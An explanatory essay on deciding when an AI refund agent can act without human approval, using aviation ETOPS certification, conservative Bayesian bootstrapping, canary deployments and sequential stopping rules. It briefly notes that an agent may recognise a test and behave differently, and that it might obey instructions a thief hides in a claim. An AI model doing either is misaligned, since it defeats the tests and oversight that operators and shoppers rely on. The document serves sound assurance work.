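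An aircraft type normally received this permission in stages. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), a type became eligible to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport once the world fleet had accumulated 250,000 engine-hours reliably, and up to 180 minutes after at least another year at 120. The standard for 180 minutes was 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. At that rate, 250,000 engine-hours would include about five shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate of the shutdown rate.

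Boeing wanted the 777 to be approved, from its first day in service, to fly routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport. In its *Special Conditions* (1994), the FAA accepted five kinds of evidence in place of the service record and stated that none was sufficient on its own.

| Evidence | What Boeing had to do | What the retailer could offer for its agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design for reliability | Prevent engine shutdowns, as well as making them survivable | Limits on payments, and a hold on suspicious ones |
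| Lessons from earlier aircraft | Design out problems that had caused shutdowns or diversions | Known frauds and past refund errors |
| Tests | Run one engine of each type for 3,000 cycles, and fly one aircraft with each type for 1,000 | Sandbox tests and replay |
| Demonstrated reliability | Have no more trouble in testing than approved 180-minute aircraft had in service | A comparison with a similar agent already acting alone, if one exists |
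| Problem tracking | Fix every relevant problem before approval, and report new ones afterwards | An incident log and somebody obliged to act on it |

A cycle is the engine's work over one flight, including take-off, which strains it most. The FAA conceded that these tests could not establish a shutdown rate with much statistical confidence, and it set no numerical rate for the 777 to meet. By the end of May 1995, the test aircraft had flown just over 3,670 hours, according to Flight International, or about 7,340 engine-hours. Engines with ten times the permitted shutdown rate would have had a 23% chance of completing those hours without a shutdown.

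The FAA relied instead on what it knew about how engines fail. On aircraft it had already assessed for ETOPS, 99% of the problems that caused shutdowns had appeared within 3,000 cycles. Most were flaws in design or manufacture that thorough testing could have found, and random failures played a small part. The FAA also looked at the Airbus A320, whose shutdown rate four months after entering service was 0.14 per 1,000 engine-hours, seven times the 180-minute standard. But the aircraft had only two shutdowns in its first two years, and the rate fell below the standard as the fleet flew more hours. The FAA concluded that the engine had been reliable from the start and that the early record was too short to show it.

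Two of the seven commenters on the proposal opposed approving the 777 for 180 minutes without service experience. One of them suggested starting at 120 minutes and moving to 180 after 20,000 engine-hours for engines derived from older designs, or 50,000 for engines with new technology. The FAA rejected this and approved the 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines for 180 minutes on 30 May 1995, about a week before its first commercial flight.

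European regulators were more cautious. The aviation reporter Guy Norris wrote that the Joint Aviation Authorities would allow no more than 120 minutes at entry into service. They would want 50,000 acceptable engine-hours before allowing 180 minutes for the version with General Electric engines. European airlines started with a 120-minute limit, according to Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful*.

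The American approval still relied partly on the service record. Boeing had to track problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of airline service, the amount the old rule had required beforehand. Over the same period, a test engine had to accumulate cycles ahead of the most-used engine in the fleet, so that wear would show up on the ground first. Airlines also needed their own approval for maintenance and procedures. Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) describes a gradual path for airlines, which starts at 75 or 90 minutes and adds about a year of experience, and an accelerated one that allows up to 180 minutes immediately.

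The FAA found weaknesses in the method when it reviewed the tests in 2003. Inspectors who took the 3,000-cycle engines apart had recorded some worn or abnormal parts as minor deviations, but the same conditions later caused shutdowns or diversions in service. The FAA judged that a more thorough inspection could have revealed most of the early failure types. It also noted that only 91 of the 1,000 test flights had lasted two hours or more, although ETOPS is meant for long cruises. Trapped water can freeze on a long cruise, for example, but probably not on a test stand at sea level. The FAA proposed mandatory inspections and longer test flights.

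### Why this is harder with learned software

An engine does the same job whether the nearest airport is one hour away or three. The higher tier makes a shutdown more dangerous but not much more likely, so experience from short routes is good evidence for long ones. The refund agent's job, however, changes when it no longer needs approval, because nobody corrects it midway and shoppers can learn which claims it pays.

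Engineers can also speed up an engine's wear on a test stand. Running the agent 3,000 times on the same kettle claim wouldn't wear anything out, and it would reveal little about a claim the agent has never seen. The FAA's 99% figure came from a history of similar engines, but there is no comparable history for estimating how many decisions it takes to expose most of a new agent's faults. Inspection is also less useful for agents, because engineers can see a cracked part before it fails, but researchers can't yet examine a language model and reliably find the errors it has not made. Unlike an engine, an agent may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

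The aviation case supports using design limits, past failures and severe tests as evidence. But the aircraft also had a second engine that could keep it flying while the first one's reliability was still partly an assumption. The retailer would need a similarly dependable backup, such as the program that holds suspicious payments, before it could rely as heavily on advance evidence.

### What is left for real operation

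If the agent does well in all these tests, the retailer has a higher prior confidence, meaning the probability that the agent is good enough, as judged before it operates at the new tier. The retailer will know most about the agent's first decision on an ordinary claim, and much less about how it handles claims that take several steps with nobody stepping in. These multi-step claims accumulate slowly. If they make up one claim in ten, a trial on 5% of traffic that collects 30,000 claims of any kind in 30 days would need 300 days to collect 30,000 multi-step ones. The retailer could send more multi-step claims to the agent, but it would then have to count them separately, because the mix would no longer match its normal business.

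Shoppers can't react to the agent's independent payments until it makes some. Even then, if the retailer randomly sends 5% of claims to the agent, a thief who tries the same story 20 times will reach it only once on average. A trial with little fraud could mean that thieves have had little chance to learn, and they would learn faster at full volume.

The retailer also has to find out how long it takes to notice a bad payment and recover the money. It can rehearse part of this by planting a fault in the sandbox and timing how long employees take to switch the agent off. But the employees know that a fault is coming, and the rehearsal doesn't test recovery because no bank or shopper has to give the money back.

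## Using a little safe operation to justify more

At this point the retailer has some prior confidence in its agent but no experience of it acting alone. It can't show that the agent will be safe for years, but it only has to decide about the next few weeks. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how much further operation a short clean record can justify. It replaces a claim about the long-run rate, such as "at most one grave error in a million decisions", with a claim about the next period of operation, such as "a 94% chance of no grave error in the next 25,000 decisions".

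In what the paper calls confidence bootstrapping, a little confidence permits a little operation, and if that goes well, the added confidence permits more. Developers of driverless cars already work this way by instinct. For each mishap-free record, the paper calculates a confidence horizon, which is the amount of further operation over which the chance of a mishap stays below an accepted limit.

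### The cautious bound

A textbook Bayesian calculation would start from a probability for every error rate the agent might have, which is more detail than the retailer has evidence for. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two probabilities that the retailer can defend. The retailer then assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

The simplest form needs one number, P, the prior confidence that the agent will never make a grave error at this tier. Otherwise the agent is faulty, with an unknown error rate. Suppose it has made 5,000 decisions alone without a grave error, and the retailer asks about the next 25,000. Let r be the future operation divided by the past operation, here 5. Let x be the chance that a faulty agent gets through the first 5,000 decisions cleanly. The two stretches together are 1 + r times as long as the first, so the faulty agent's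 chance of getting through both is x^(1+r). The retailer wants the chance that both stretches are clean, divided by the chance that the first one is:

[P + (1 − P)x^(1+r)] / [P + (1 − P)x].

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that makes the fraction lowest. If x is close to 0, a faulty agent would almost certainly have made an error already, so the clean record all but rules one out. If x is close to 1, a faulty agent errs so rarely that the next stretch will probably be clean too. The worst case lies in between. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the fraction at its lowest point equals (1 + r)x^r.

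For P = 0.9 and r = 5, the fraction is lowest at x = 0.69, where it is 0.94, the figure in the paper. At that x, a faulty agent makes a grave error about once in 13,500 decisions. If 900 of 1,000 agents never make one and the other 100 make them at that rate, about 69 of the faulty agents complete the first 5,000 decisions without a grave error, and 11 of those also complete the next 25,000 without one. So 969 agents pass the first stretch and 911 of them, or 94%, pass the second. Any other error rate for the 100 faulty agents, or any mixture of rates, would give a higher percentage.

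Given the same record but no prior belief, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance that the next 25,000 will be failure-free at only 17%, and the difference comes entirely from P.

Bishop and colleagues tabulate the prior confidence that a decision-maker needs. The second column below applies their multiples to the retailer's 5,000 clean decisions.

| Future operation as a multiple of past | Further decisions after 5,000 clean ones | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
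|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 25,000 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 50,000 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 500,000 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A retailer that is only 82% sure of its agent can still be 95% confident about the next 5,000 decisions. By the bottom row, the clean record adds almost no confidence.

This caution can greatly increase the number of clean runs required. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares it with the common shortcut of treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With the shortcut, an assessor needs 4,602 clean runs to be 99% confident that the next 46 will also be clean. If the assessor keeps only two points of that prior distribution and assumes the worst about the rest,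 the requirement can rise to 46,861. Most of the apparent reduction in testing therefore came from details of the prior that nobody had evidence for.

The same approach can reduce the exposure needed to support a claim about a rate. If the mileage record were the only evidence, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million would be enough for somebody who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. The prior odds are then 9 to 1 in favour of the cars, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. A car slightly more dangerous than a human driver has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while a car 100 times safer than a human driver has a 99% chance. A clean record therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.1, which raises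 them to about 19 to 1. But 69 million miles is still a lot of driving, and 90% confidence in a hundredfold margin is a strong starting assumption.

The worst case in that calculation is a car just over the limit. For the refund agent, it was an error rate of 1 in 13,500, a figure that depended on how far ahead the retailer was looking. Zhao and colleagues warn that no single worst case suits every question, and that an assessor who reuses one from a different question can get an overly optimistic answer.

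### How fast operation can grow

The horizon is an amount of operation, so a larger deployment uses it up sooner. If the retailer gives the agent 5% of its traffic, the agent makes the 5,000 clean decisions in five days and the next 25,000 in 25 days. It would make those 25,000 in five days at a quarter of the traffic, or in 30 hours at full volume.

With a fixed number of vehicles, the past record and the horizon can both be measured in calendar time. Suppose the horizon is five times the past record at the required confidence and P. Two clean months of a one-year pilot then cover the other ten. For a fixed set of trucks in a mine with a planned life of 30 years, five clean years cover the remaining 25.

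If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of the time elapsed. Total operation therefore reaches six times its present amount when the elapsed time is √6, or about 2.45, times what it is now. This makes the horizon about 1.45 times the time already elapsed, whatever the production rate. A retailer that moved another 1% of its traffic to the agent every day would, after ten clean days, have a horizon of about 14 more days.

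A jump in the growth rate shortens the horizon. In one of the paper's examples, the horizon is 7.2 years after five years of steady production. If the manufacturer then doubles production, the horizon falls to 5.8 years. If the manufacturer quadruples production instead, the horizon falls to 4.5 years and takes about three clean years to recover.

In another example, a company runs five vehicles on a protected site for two years and then starts adding ten a month. The horizon drops to ten months when production starts. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. Bishop and colleagues describe the horizon as a time buffer for decision-makers. A longer horizon gives the company more time to investigate anything odd.

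### Where the first step gets its support

The paper gives an example for cars on public roads that starts with a single test vehicle. Simulation, laboratory tests and driving on closed circuits have made the developer 80% confident that the car causes no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. The developer wants 90% confidence of no accident during testing, which gives a horizon of three times the distance already driven.

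| Period | Test vehicles | Clean record at the end, in vehicle-months | Further operation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1 | 1 | 3 vehicle-months |
| Second month | 3 | 4 | 12 vehicle-months |
| Third month | 9 | 13 | 39 vehicle-months |

After the third month, the nine vehicles could run for another 4.3 months. The calculation assumes that a car within the accident limit never has an accident. At 10,000 kilometres per vehicle per month, a car within the limit would have at most about a 1% chance of an accident in the first 100 vehicle-months, so the assumption introduces little error at that scale.

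But the first row has no past operation to support it, so the worst case is a faulty car that crashes immediately, and the bound is P. The developer therefore sends out the first vehicle with 80% confidence, less than the 90% it requires in every later month. To meet its own standard from the start, it would need P to be 90% before the first drive.

The refund agent is in the same position. With P at 90%, the retailer can be 90% confident that the first 5,000 decisions will contain no grave error. If they go well, it can be 94% confident about the next 25,000. The clean run is useful because it cuts the worst-case chance of a grave error from 10% to 6%, but someone had to accept the 10% risk first. Confidence bootstrapping starts the loop from other evidence, so it still depends on that evidence being good.

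The argument therefore depends on P. Bishop and colleagues leave open how much confidence good development practice and thorough checking should produce, but they point out that some expensively developed and verified systems have had very high failure rates in operation. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. For the refund agent, P has to be estimated from the sandbox, the replay, shadow mode and the approval log, despite their gaps.

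If the retailer overstates P, its final confidence will also be too high. Suppose it sets P at 90% when its evidence supports only 60%. After 5,000 clean decisions, it would be 94% confident in the next 25,000, when it should be only 73% confident. Those clean decisions wouldn't expose the overstatement, because about two-thirds of the worst-case faulty agents would also make 5,000 decisions without an error.

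### What has to stay true

The calculation assumes that the chance of a mishap per decision will stay the same, which requires an unchanged system doing the same work in the same conditions. Bishop and colleagues expect this to hold for vehicles with limited tasks in protected places, such as a crane in a factory or a metro train. For cars sold to the public, they expect it to hold only for short periods between upgrades, unless the developer can show that each upgrade did no harm. They also warn that driving in summer may not predict safety in winter, and that one test vehicle can't sample every region where the fleet will run.

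Like the zero-failure rule, the calculation assumes that mishaps are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, test what happens when the assessor has some doubt about this. Clean operation raises the worst-case confidence at first, but the confidence then levels off and falls towards zero. This happens because quiet conditions can persist, so a very long clean run may mean only that the system has stayed in them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reaches the same result. A retailer with 100,000 clean decisions and no attempted thefts has mostly learned that no thieves came, so it should count attempted thefts as well as decisions.

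The simplest form of the method also works only if there is a real chance that the system will never fail. Bishop and colleagues think this is plausible for a very simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes for a fixed obstacle, but not for a car's control functions, which are complex and rely on machine learning. It is surely implausible for a language model that decides refunds. The simple program that holds suspicious payments is a better candidate, but it can't stop every grave error.

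For complex systems, the paper replaces "never fails" with "fails no more often than some very low rate". Suppose the retailer is 90% confident that its agent makes no more than one grave error in 1,000,000 decisions. An agent exactly at that limit has a 2.5% chance of a grave error in 25,000 decisions, which lowers the 94% to about 92%. The correction grows with the period. However long the clean record, the method can't treat the agent as better than the limit, so a retailer that wants 95% confidence can never look more than about 51,000 decisions ahead, or two and a half days at full volume. To look further ahead, it needs separate evidence that the true rate is lower. Bishop and colleagues suggest that car makers could collect such evidence through simulation and other checks while the fleet is running, but they say that whether this would be enough still needs to be studied.

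The method suits grave errors better than ordinary harmful ones. At the retailer's limit of 1 in 10,000, an acceptable agent would make two or three harmful errors in 25,000 decisions, so it would be wrong to claim that the next stretch will have none. The retailer can count these errors directly instead.

With only P specified, a single mishap reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because it proves that the agent is faulty and the worst case is then an agent that fails almost every time. Bishop and colleagues argue that this is reasonable early in operation. If a car should have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres and has one in the first 100,000, the developer ought to be alarmed. But even an acceptable system will have a mishap if it runs for long enough. An agent exactly at the retailer's grave limit has about a 10% chance of a mishap within 100,000 decisions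 and about a 50% chance within 700,000, which is 35 days at full volume.

With a more detailed prior, confidence can recover after a failure. The assessor has to give probabilities for at least three ranges of failure rate and have good evidence that the system is very reliable, though not perfect. In Salako and Muhammad's 2025 example, the assessor who needed 46,861 clean runs would need 52,320 runs in total if one failed, and 75,760 if two did. With other priors, no number of clean runs after a failure is enough.

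### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks bootstrapping schemes won't do what their users hope. In his 2022 talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, he argued that building up a record of testing without mishaps puts other road users at undue risk. He said the same of "probably perfect" arguments, which resemble the simplest use of P, and of the phased releases that companies use to argue that an update is safe.

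The arithmetic gives him considerable support. A developer that can honestly claim only even odds, P = 50%, gets a horizon of a fifth of its past record at 95% confidence, and it exposes the public to as much as a 50% chance of a mishap along the way. Going slowly limits how many trips a faulty system makes before its first failure shows, which helps only if somebody then stops it. It doesn't make the system less likely to fail on a given trip. A developer with weak evidence can therefore be taking a serious risk at each step, even if it follows a careful-looking schedule of one, three and nine vehicles.

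Koopman's alternative is to bootstrap on the safety case instead of the mileage. He and Wagner had already described a similar idea, which they called "positive trust balance". The car industry usually aims for a positive risk balance, meaning that autonomous cars turn out safer than human drivers, which only years of accident data can confirm. Koopman and Wagner ask what would justify trusting a developer before that data exists. They would accept less confidence at deployment in exchange for stricter feedback from the field.

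That feedback uses safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines one as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument. For example, the retailer's safety case might claim that thieves rarely get as far as requesting a payment to a new card, with a threshold of five such requests a day. If there were 40 in one day, the retailer would know that its argument had failed, even if the hold program stopped them all and the mishap count stayed at zero.

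In their February 2020 blog post, Koopman and Wagner ask a developer four questions: whether the technology is as safe as anyone can measure, whether the engineering meets rigorous standards that go beyond testing, whether the developer will keep learning from field data over the life of each vehicle, and whether its safety culture is open to outsiders. A retailer could answer the question about measured safety with its sandbox, replay and shadow results, and the one about field data with a list of indicators and a named person who has to act on them. The other two are harder to answer, since no engineering standard for refund agents has a record comparable to that of aviation standards, and shoppers cannot inspect a retailer's safety culture.

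None of the four answers is a number, so the retailer can't use them to decide whether to start with 500 decisions or 50,000. "As safe as we can measure" is also a weak assurance when the measurements are poor. Road users face an unproven risk in this scheme too.

The two camps are closer than the talk suggests. Bishop and colleagues also describe their method as a way of updating a safety case from operation, and they thank Koopman for comments on earlier drafts. Their P has to come from the kind of safety case he wants. They disagree about how much further operation a clean run should justify. The bound shows that it should justify some if P is well supported, but Koopman is right that it gives a false sense of progress if P is poorly supported. In that case, the retailer would do better to spend the time improving its evidence.

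The paper describes its aim as more modest than certifying a system for life, and says the field needs case studies on how to choose P from real evidence. It also says that where the assumptions don't strictly hold, the model should still help people understand what happens when a fleet grows, even if nobody trusts its numbers. In a later talk, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) recommended strict monitoring in operation and "backup" arguments that make smaller claims with higher confidence.

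Strigini (2023) also doubts that many organisations will want to write P down. He observed that people may accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, but they are uneasy about being unsure what that probability is, and few want to defend "gambling with people's lives". He wondered whether keeping that second uncertainty out of the official calculation might have advantages, such as preventing some kinds of corruption in the process. But if the retailer's managers start the agent without writing down a P, they accept the same risk, and nobody can later check whether their confidence was reasonable.

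## Running a canary deployment

Once the retailer has a prior confidence it can defend, it still has to decide which claims the agent handles alone first, for how long, and what would end the trial. Software engineers face similar decisions when they release a new version. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's workbook on reliability engineering, explains how they use canary deployments for this. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because gas affected the birds before it affected people.

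Engineers send a small share of traffic to the new version (the canary) and keep the rest on the old one, which serves as the control group. They compare the two on a few measures chosen beforehand. If the canary does clearly worse, they send its traffic back to the old version (a rollback). Otherwise, they send it more traffic. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives, but because the canary gets only 5% of traffic, the service as a whole fails 1% of requests.

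The two groups run at the same time because conditions change. Comparing Monday's new version with Sunday's old one would mostly measure the difference between the two days. Google also advises recording results separately for each group, since a 1% overall error rate can look like ordinary noise. If the refund agent handled 1% of the shop's 20,000 daily claims and wrongly refused a fifth of those, it would affect 40 shoppers a day, and the shop-wide complaint count would hardly change.

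### What changes when the release is more autonomy

In the retailer's canary, both groups use the same model, prompts and tools. An employee still approves decisions in the control group but not in the canary group, so the difference in results measures the effect of that approval. Reviewers have to check both groups afterwards with equal care, preferably without knowing which group a decision came from.

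Google's example involves failures that are frequent and visible within seconds. A bad refund may not be discovered until weeks later, when the money is gone, and the worst errors may be too rare to occur during the canary. A thief's story that fools the agent once will also probably fool every copy of it, whereas human employees make different mistakes, so the next one may not be fooled.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes rules for adopting changes that an agent suggests to its own prompts, memory or tools. For an agent that can modify records or trigger outside actions, Lonkar thinks shadow mode or human approval may be more suitable than a live canary. The retailer has already used both, and neither can show what happens when the agent acts without approval. If the retailer goes ahead with a canary, it should follow Lonkar's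 rule that the agent may not change during the canary. Otherwise, an agent that stores lessons from each claim would soon differ from the version that passed the tests.

### Choosing which claims go in

The retailer can divide its traffic in several ways.

| Unit of exposure | In the refund trial | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One claim in 100, at random | Resembles the whole business | One shopper's claims can land in both groups |
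| User | One shopper in 100, with all their claims | Keeps each shopper's history together | A few shoppers with many claims can dominate |
| Customer | One of several companies using the agent | Easy to staff, explain and reverse | Its claims may be unlike the others' |
| Type of action | Refunds under $50 only | Limits the cost of each mistake | Gives no evidence about larger refunds |

Google warns that a canary's reply to one request can alter the next one, which may go to the control group. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim and the shopper resubmits it to an employee, the agent's mistake affects the control group's results. Assigning all of a shopper's requests to the same group avoids most of this. It also gives a thief who keeps using one account repeated chances to exploit the agent, which the trial needs to reveal.

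The retailer could combine this with a limit of $200 per refund. It would then have evidence only for refunds up to $200, and would need another trial before raising the limit.

A common mistake is to test the agent on easy customers first and apply the result to everyone. Suppose long-standing shoppers make 80% of claims and new accounts make the rest. The agent makes a harmful error in 1 in 20,000 claims from long-standing shoppers and 1 in 1,000 from new accounts. The overall rate is about 1 in 4,200, more than twice the retailer's limit of 1 in 10,000. In a trial of 30,000 claims from long-standing shoppers alone, the agent has a 22% chance of making no harmful error. If the trial has the same mix of customers as the full set of claims, the chance is less than 1 in 1,000.

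Starting with long-standing shoppers can still make sense, because the retailer knows them and can more easily recover a wrong payment. But the retailer should start a separate count when it admits new accounts.

### Share and duration

The table shows how soon an error would turn up at 1% of traffic, or 200 decisions a day, if reviewers noticed every error immediately.

| True error rate | Chance of having seen one after 5 days | After 15 days | After 150 days |
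|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |

A two-week canary therefore works well for detecting an agent that is ten times worse than the limit. It is far too small to test for grave errors, so the retailer still needs the program that holds suspicious payments.

The choice of share is less obvious than it looks. Google's simple model assumes that engineers find a fault equally fast with or without a canary, so the damage is proportional to the share of traffic exposed. That works when failures are common. When errors are rare, a smaller canary also takes longer to produce the first one. Let p be the true error rate, s the share, V the daily volume, c the fraction of errors that reviewers notice, and D the number of days between an error and the moment the agent stops because of it. If the retailer stops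 the agent at the first error it notices, the expected number of errors is

1/c + sVpD.

The share of traffic appears only in the second term. Suppose the error rate is 1 in 1,000, reviewers notice half the errors, and the retailer takes ten days to notice one and stop the agent. It can then expect about four errors at 1% of traffic, 12 at 5% and 202 at 100%. A small share therefore mainly limits the errors made during the delay. If the retailer could react within an hour, the expected total would be under three even at 100% of traffic.

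How long a canary should run depends on how late harm shows up. Google says it should last at least as long as one unit of work, which for some systems takes far longer than a web request. A refund is finished only when the payment is no longer likely to be disputed. If nearly all disputes arrive within 45 days, then after 60 days only the decisions from the first 15 days are old enough to count as clean, or 3,000 of the 12,000 the agent has made. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) describes a similar problem in website sign-up experiments, where the result can depend on how long the analyst waits before deciding that a visitor won't sign up.

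The trial also has to end before the vendor replaces the model. If the vendor replaces it every three months, the retailer can't finish a 150-day trial at 1%. At 5% it would need 30 days, plus 45 days for disputes. Google recommends starting with a small stage to look for the clearest signs of trouble, then running a larger one. The retailer could run 1% for 15 days to find common faults and check how quickly it learns of problems before moving to 5%.

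### What to measure

Google suggests ranking possible metrics by how well they reveal problems that users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. If the thresholds are too strict, the canary raises so many false alarms that operators start ignoring it.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes canaries at the streaming company Netflix, which measures the delay between pressing play and seeing the film. A new version can leave the average delay unchanged but give a few viewers very long delays, so Netflix compares the whole distribution. Films that never start have no delay to measure, so Netflix also counts successful starts. In one canary, a drop in that count exposed a bug that stopped playback on several kinds of device.

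The same thing could happen with refunds. If the agent pays the easy claims and refuses the difficult ones, the average time to a refund falls because refused claims aren't included in it. The retailer should also compare refunds paid per 100 claims in each group, harmful errors found on review, disputed payments, and refused shoppers who write again.

Some harmful errors go unnoticed. For example, an honest shopper whom the agent turns away may shop elsewhere without complaining. If reviewers notice only half of all harmful errors, an agent with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 39% chance of being caught within five days instead of 63%. The final claim would also be weaker, because 30,000 apparently clean decisions would support only a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 5,000.

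Planted errors give an estimate of what reviewers miss, but an unrepresentative check can be badly misleading, as a simulation by Lonkar shows. In the simulation, an automatic scorer overrated harmful updates by 0.25 on a one-point scale. A rule that used the scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns. A rule that first corrected the scores, using a separate sample checked by a more reliable method, accepted none. But when that sample came from cases where the scorer was off by only 0.05, the same rule accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns.

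### Limiting the total loss

Even a well-designed review can miss a fault, so the retailer needs a limit on losses that doesn't depend on anyone noticing. If the average refund is $40, a canary of 200 decisions a day would normally pay out at most about $8,000 daily. One thief with an expensive order could exceed that in a single claim. The payment system, rather than the agent, could enforce a maximum of $200 per refund and $10,000 per day.

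If the retailer then takes three days to discover a fault, it can lose at most $30,000. If the fault only shows up in disputes after 45 days, the retailer could lose $450,000. A cap on unreviewed payments partly limits these losses. With a $20,000 cap, the agent has to pause once it has paid out that much without review, so it automatically slows down when reviewers fall behind.

A payment cap doesn't protect shoppers whom the agent wrongly refuses, since refusals cost the retailer nothing at the time. In the first stage, the retailer could let the agent make payments on its own but send every refusal to an employee. That would reduce the harm from wrongful refusals that go unnoticed, but the trial would then provide no evidence about unsupervised refusals.

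### Checking the results every day

When a canary runs for weeks, its managers should look at the results every morning so that they can stop a bad agent early. However, an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at a sample size fixed in advance. Each further look makes it more likely that random variation will produce a convincing result. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, call such intervals "wholly unreliable" when people monitor an experiment continuously and act on what they see.

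Lindon and colleagues tested this by simulating 100 comparisons between two identical groups, running a test after every new pair of observations. The tests should have raised false alarms at most 5% of the time. Two standard tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms, while one designed for repeated checks raised none. In a simulation of survey experiments, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found a false-positive rate of about 35% when researchers checked the results after every ten respondents. The version designed for repeated checks kept the rate below 5%.

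A valid method for the retailer starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every decision. Let L be the limit, 1 in 10,000, and let a be some other rate. After n decisions with k noticed errors, the score is

(a/L)^k × [(1 − a)/(1 − L)]^(n−k).

The score is the probability of the record if the true rate were a, divided by its probability if the rate were L. When the true rate is L, each new observation multiplies the score by 1 on average, because L × (a/L) + (1 − L) × (1 − a)/(1 − L) = 1. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't rise on average has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The retailer can therefore check as often as it likes and act when the score reaches 20. Lindon and Malek base their stopping rule on the same principle.

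The retailer needs two such scores. For the danger score, it sets *a* at 1 in 1,000, so each error multiplies the score by 10 and each clean decision lowers it slightly. For the safety score, it sets *a* at 1 in 100,000, so each error divides the score by 10 and each clean decision raises it slightly. The first score to reach 20 determines the result of the trial.

| Harmful errors noticed | Roll back if all occurred within | The limit has support after |
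|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 33,300 decisions |
| 1 | – | 58,900 decisions |
| 2 | 1,790 decisions, or 9 days at 1% | 84,500 decisions |
| 3 | 4,350 decisions, or 22 days at 1% | 110,000 decisions |

An agent that errs once in 1,000 decisions has a 53% chance of triggering a rollback within nine days and an 83% chance within 22. Stopping at the first error would catch it sooner, but would also stop 26% of agents whose error rate is exactly at the limit within 15 days. Because the retailer checks results daily, a trial with no errors needs 33,300 decisions instead of 30,000, and one with a single error needs 58,900 instead of 47,400.

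These figures assume that errors are independent and that reviewers notice all of them. For grave errors, the retailer can set a rule instead of using a score, so that one confirmed payment to an account thief stops the canary until somebody has explained the error.

Lindon and Malek's own test compares counts between groups, so it needs no fixed limit. If the canary and an equally large control group are equally safe, each new error is as likely to come from one as from the other. If all n errors so far came from the canary, the simplest version of their score is 2^n/(n + 1), which first exceeds 20 at the eighth error. The test remains valid if fraud doubles before Christmas, as long as it doubles in both groups. But it is slow when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and 200 decisions a day, eight errors take about 40 days.

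Repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. If a vendor repairs its agent after every failed canary and tries again, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes could be as high as 40%, even if all ten are just over the limit. Lonkar divides one error allowance among all attempts, so each later version needs stronger evidence, and the count doesn't restart after a rollback.

### A rollback that has been tried

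A stopping rule works only if somebody can act on it. Lonkar wants someone to have explicit authority to stop each canary, and wants the rollback procedure to be tested. The retailer could switch the agent back to needing approval on an ordinary day in the first week and time the switch. The test would show whether employees can take over half-finished claims, such as one where the agent has asked for a photograph that the shopper hasn't yet sent.

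At 1% of traffic, the employees can easily take back 200 claims a day, but at 50% they would have to take back 10,000, a full day's approvals for five people. A retailer that has already moved those five people to other jobs can no longer roll back, even if its software supports it.

Rolling back the tier also doesn't recover refunds the agent has already paid. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before the canary starts and preparing compensating actions for them. For refunds, these would include asking the bank to recall a payment and reopening claims the agent refused.

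### Pooling results from several customers

A vendor may want to combine the records of everyone who uses its agent. If the agent makes 200 decisions a day at each of ten retailers, the combined record reaches 30,000 decisions in 15 days. If all of them are clean, that record supports an average error rate of at most 1 in 10,000 across the ten retailers. Each retailer's own 3,000 decisions support a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 for that retailer.

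The average applies to each retailer only if the agent's errors are about equally likely everywhere. That requires the same model version, tools and refund rules, a similar mix of claims, and equally careful reviewers at each retailer. The vendor must also count every retailer that started, including any that left after a bad week. Lonkar notes that a single overall score can hide harm to a subgroup, but that testing many subgroups separately requires more data. A reasonable compromise is to publish the worst retailer's result next to the average.

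Pooling is most useful for grave errors. One retailer making 200 decisions a day would need 41 years to collect the 3 million clean decisions that a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 requires. A hundred such retailers could collect them in 150 days. Pooling makes sense for weaknesses in the model itself, such as obeying instructions that a thief has hidden in a claim, but makes less sense for faults in one retailer's own settings, such as a wrongly entered returns deadline.

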